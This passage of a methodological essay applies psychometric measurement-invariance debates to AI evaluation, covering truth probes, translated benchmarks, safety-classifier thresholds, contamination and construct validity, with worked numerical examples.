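The first question has the larger loading in A and the smaller one in B, so metric invariance fails even though people in both countries understand the questions the same way.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) answer in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that this argument ignores factor models designed for ordered categories. In the example, a model that included the limits of the scale would recover equal loadings. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason not to fit straight lines to bounded answers, but not to give up testing. Benchmark accuracy is also bounded, at 0% and 100%, and IRT allows for that. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) especially criticize the mainstream version of multiple-group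 factor analysis.

Welzel and colleagues also argue that non-invariance has few consequences, because the scores still relate to other variables as theory predicts. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, tested this on an eight-item scale of system justification, the belief that one's society is fair and legitimate. The scale fails scalar invariance across 30 countries, but the countries' average scores still correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good governance. Adjusting the scores for non-invariance reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened the correlation with governance. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the adjustment removed real differences.

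Meuleman and colleagues object that this kind of validation already assumes comparable scores. If people in well-governed countries were more inclined to agree with any statement, their scores could correlate with governance whatever they believed. That bias is an unlikely explanation, because the reverse-scored item "Our society needs to be radically restructured" had a correlation of 0.72 with governance, and a habit of agreeing would have lowered that correlation. But a correlation of 0.60 is still compatible with large errors about individual countries. India scored high on system justification despite low governance scores, and we can't tell from the correlation whether Indians hold these beliefs more strongly or use the scale differently.

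*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) discusses a more general argument that Robitzsch and Lüdtke made in 2023. Non-invariance means that the gap between two groups varies from question to question. The effect of a medical treatment also varies from patient to patient, and researchers still report its average. If a fixed set of questions defines what researchers want to measure, the average gap over those questions has a clear meaning. Dropping questions whose gap differs from the rest would change that definition. It could also lead researchers to compare Poland with Germany on one set of questions and Poland with Austria on another.

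This defence works for some scores. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which is the sum of the drinks people report, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. A benchmark score can be treated similarly if its users want only the average over a known set of tasks. Meuleman and colleagues complain that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating people's values this way. The defence is weaker still for probes, because researchers use a dataset's average probe score only to infer something else, such as how many of the statements are true.

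How much the adjustments matter also depends on the data. Bratt compared simple averages with adjusted factor scores for social and political trust, using data from 546,954 European Social Survey respondents in 39 countries. At the country level, the two sets of scores were practically indistinguishable, though simple averages can give confidence intervals that are too narrow. For system justification, the raw and adjusted scores correlated at only 0.44.

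### Biases that cancel and biases that add up

One reason for such different results is that item biases can cancel in one questionnaire and add up in another. Suppose a researcher averages four readouts of truth, all with a loading of 1, and compares dataset B with dataset A. The average of η is 0.2 higher in B because 60% of its statements are true, compared with 50% in A. The datasets' intercepts also differ, by the same absolute amounts in both cases below.

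| | Biases cancel | Biases add up |
|---|---|---|
| Readout 1, intercept in B minus A | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Readout 2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Readout 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Readout 4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average bias | 0 | 0.2 |
| Measured gap (true gap 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Squared deviations from the average bias, summed | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the first case, scalar invariance fails but the comparison is still exactly right. In the second case, the measured gap is twice the true gap.

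The last row shows a problem with judging invariance by model fit. A scalar model can absorb the average bias by changing the estimated average of η, so only deviations from that average bias worsen the fit. If the readouts have equal error variances, the misfit is about nine times as large in the harmless case as in the harmful one. A researcher who relied on fit alone would be more likely to reject the correct comparison.

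Using more indicators helps if their biases are unrelated. If each bias has a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging four indicators reduces it to 0.1, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02. If the biases have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation stays above about 0.11 no matter how many indicators are averaged. Probes trained on the same statements probably have correlated biases, as do benchmark questions translated by the same language model.

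Averaging over more people or statements reduces random error, but not a bias that all the answers share. According to Bratt, Welzel and colleagues argue that averaging over a whole country removes most measurement error and even resolves non-invariance. But if a translation makes everyone in a country answer half a point higher, the average of a million answers is also half a point too high.

### Approximate invariance

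Exact equality across many groups is implausible, so some methods require only that the differences be small, or that most of them be.

One method uses a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researcher expects before seeing the data. Each difference between groups in a loading or intercept gets a normal prior centred on zero. A prior variance of 0.01, for example, means that the researcher expects 95% of the differences to fall between about −0.2 and 0.2. All the differences are estimated at once, and the prior pulls each estimate towards zero, more strongly when there are few data.

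The other is the alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014. It starts from the configural model and chooses a mean and variance of the latent variable for each group. Every choice fits the data equally well, because changing the variable's zero point or unit doesn't change the model's predictions. The method penalizes each difference between groups in a loading or intercept, and picks the means and variances that give the smallest total penalty.

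Alignment penalizes each difference by roughly its square root. One difference of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.89, while two of 0.4 give a total of 1.26, so alignment favors a few large differences over many moderate ones. A normal prior amounts to a penalty on the squared difference. The penalty is then 0.64 for the single large difference and 0.32 for the two smaller ones, so the normal prior favors many moderate differences.

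The choice can change the result. In the table, two groups have the same average ability and take five items with equal loadings. The first row uses the biases from Wallin and Huang's example, where two of the five items favour group B.

| Advantage to group B on the five items | B's estimated lead, normal prior | B's estimated lead, alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| −0.5, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

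The true lead is zero in both rows, and the figures assume large samples and an exact square-root penalty. The normal prior puts the zero point at the mean of the biases, so its estimate is correct when the biases cancel out. Alignment selects a value that several items nearly share, and in the second row it wrongly treats the three items between 0.2 and 0.4 as unbiased.

Asparouhov and Muthén expect alignment to be the less biased method in general. Robitzsch and Lüdtke disagree. In their experience with long cognitive tests, the biases usually look close to normally distributed, and with only a few items there is too little data to tell which pattern is correct. Simulations don't resolve the disagreement, because anyone who simulates data must first choose how the biases are distributed. This applies to Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019), who used simulations to look for conditions under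 which partial and approximate invariance allow valid comparisons.

For translated benchmarks, a little evidence seems to favour the normal prior. No prompt was fully stable in the ten-language study of harmful prompts, which looks more like the result of many moderate biases than a few large ones.

Alignment also has a rule of thumb for how many parameters can be non-invariant. Bratt reports that Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested up to 20% and later allowed more. Kusano and colleagues use a limit of 25% and found that 52% of the parameters for system justification were non-invariant. A percentage doesn't show whether the biases cancel or add up, so a researcher who wants to compare averages learns more by repeating the comparison under each assumption and checking whether the conclusion changes.

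### What different claims require

Much of the dispute concerns averages. Other claims need less than scalar invariance, and some need more.

| Claim | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| The probe detects truth in this dataset | Nothing across datasets |
| Model X is better than model Y on this benchmark | The way the benchmark works for X and for Y |
| A change in the variable is as large in B as in A | Loadings |
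| The variable's average is higher in B than in A | Loadings and intercepts, unless the biases cancel |
| One threshold gives the same error rates everywhere | The distribution of scores at each value of the variable |
| A flagged case is equally likely to be real everywhere | The same, and the share of real cases |

Ranking models requires little invariance across datasets. The expected order can stay the same even when both the loading and the intercept differ, as with the five circuits ranked on two tasks. But if the scores are equally noisy in both datasets, the ranking will contain more mistakes in the one with the lower loading, because the models' expected scores are closer together there.

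Rankings do need invariance across models. If a benchmark's scoring rule gives one developer's models three extra points because of how they format their answers, those models may rank too high in every translation of the benchmark. Comparing translations wouldn't reveal this, so the researcher would have to test invariance with developers as the groups. Even if invariance holds, a benchmark that mixes several abilities, as HarmBench seems to, ranks models on the mixture.

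Scalar invariance may not be enough to compare averages when each result is only a pass or a fail. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that strict invariance matters for such items, because errors no longer cancel. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 passes an item when its ability plus a random error exceeds 1. It passes 16% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 1, and 31% of the time if the standard deviation is 2. More noise raises the pass rate on hard items and lowers it on easy ones. Most benchmark items are pass/fail, so a dataset of hard questions with noisier scoring could make the same models look more able.

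**Decisions about single cases.** A threshold is the most demanding use. Scalar invariance ensures that people with the same level of a trait have the same expected score. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, points out that a practitioner has the opposite problem, because the score is known and the trait isn't. Two people from different groups can have the same score and different expected levels of the trait, even when scalar invariance holds. For groups A and B the difference is

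κ(1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A)C

Here κ is how much higher the trait's average is in B than in A. The reliability ω is the share of score variance that comes from the trait, and C is how far the score is above A's average, in the trait's units.

Because part of any score is error, the best estimate of a person's level lies between their score and their own group's average. If B's average is 0.5 higher than A's and the reliability is 0.8 in both groups, a person from B has an expected level 0.1 higher than a person from A with the same score. If the reliability is only 0.7 in B but still 0.8 in A, and both people score 2 below A's average, the difference is 0.35. With perfectly reliable scores, there would be no difference.

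In real data the effect can be small. Sočan reanalysed a resilience questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, that met scalar invariance between Slovenians with more and less education. The difference between the two groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for scores of 12 or lower.

Safety classifiers can face much larger differences because the share of harmful prompts varies so much. As with calibration, the meaning of a score depends on that share. For example, a fully invariant detector might catch 75% of harmful prompts and falsely flag 1% of harmless ones. If half of all prompts are harmful, 99% of the prompts it flags will be harmful, but if 1% of all prompts are harmful, that figure drops to 43%.

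In their history of invariance testing, Kusano and colleagues argue that psychologists developed the strict standards to make the selection of individual students and employees fair, and that these standards don't suit comparisons between whole societies. A classifier that blocks or allows each prompt makes decisions about individual cases, so even by their argument, it is the kind of use strict invariance was intended for.

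### Invariant measures of the wrong variable

A measure can pass every one of these tests and still track the wrong variable, as Marks and Tegmark feared for truth probes. Raykov (2024) makes this point for the factor model in general in *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. For example, a probe could pass them all while tracking how common a claim is in the model's training text instead of whether it is true. Suppose the probe scores common claims +1 and rare ones −1, and that in every dataset 95% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones are common.

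The scores of true statements then have the same distribution in every dataset, and so do the scores of false ones. The probe satisfies Meredith's definition exactly and has an AUROC of 0.95 on every dataset, but it doesn't respond to truth. A dataset of popular misconceptions and obscure facts would reveal this. Passing the test is therefore more informative when the datasets are more varied, and adding ten more with the same flaw wouldn't make it any more informative.

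Psychologists have tested whether invariance tests detect a change in what a questionnaire measures. John Protzko gave some people questions about the meaning of life and others the same questions about "gavagai", a nonsense word, and argued in 2022 that the two versions met the criteria for an invariant scale. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports that invariance was severely violated in the same kind of experiment.

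The disagreement depends largely on which level of invariance is required and which cutoff is used. In data from 1,500 people, CFI was .983 for the configural model, .981 for the metric, .977 for the scalar and .922 for the strict. If CFI may drop by at most .01 from one model to the next, a common limit, scalar invariance holds and strict invariance fails. The chi-square test rejects even the metric model. The nonsense version may also have measured something. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, which used a similar questionnaire, only 12.7% of respondents said they had given the word no meaning.

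Another experiment in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* more closely resembles benchmark contamination. Half of the participants watched a video that explained the rules behind a type of visual puzzle. Their puzzle scores were then too high for their general ability, and the invariance test detected this by comparing them with the participants who had not seen the video. If everyone had watched the video, the test would not have detected its effect. Similarly, comparing models won't reveal contamination if they have all trained on a benchmark's answers to the same extent.

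*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. This definition doesn't mention groups. The probe that detects common claims fails it as a test of truth in every dataset, because changing a statement's truth while keeping it equally common would leave the score unchanged.

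An older method uses correlations as evidence of validity. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure at least two variables, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same variable by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), while measures of different variables should correlate much less, even when they share a method (discriminant evidence).

For the truth probe, the second variable could be how common a claim is, and the second method could be asking the model directly. The researcher would need statements in which truth and commonness are unrelated. In the table, each score is the sum of the variable it measures (variance 1), an influence shared by all scores from the same method (variance 0.25) and random error (variance 0.25).

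| Correlation of the truth probe with | If it reads truth | If it reads commonness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about truth | 0.67 | 0 |
| A probe for commonness | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| The model's answers about commonness | 0 | 0.67 |

The methods have to differ substantially. Probes at neighbouring layers are too similar, and even a probe and the model's answers depend on the same network. If that network has learned a popular misconception, both methods can give the same wrong answer.

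Correlations also can't establish the causal link in Borsboom and colleagues' definition. Language model researchers can test this link more directly than psychologists can, because editing a statement is much easier than changing a person's intelligence. They can replace a common false claim with an equally common true one, see whether the score rises, and repeat the edit in each dataset. An interchange intervention doesn't replace this test, because it can show that part of the activations affects the model's answer, but not whether the statement's truth or something that usually accompanies it determined what that part contained.
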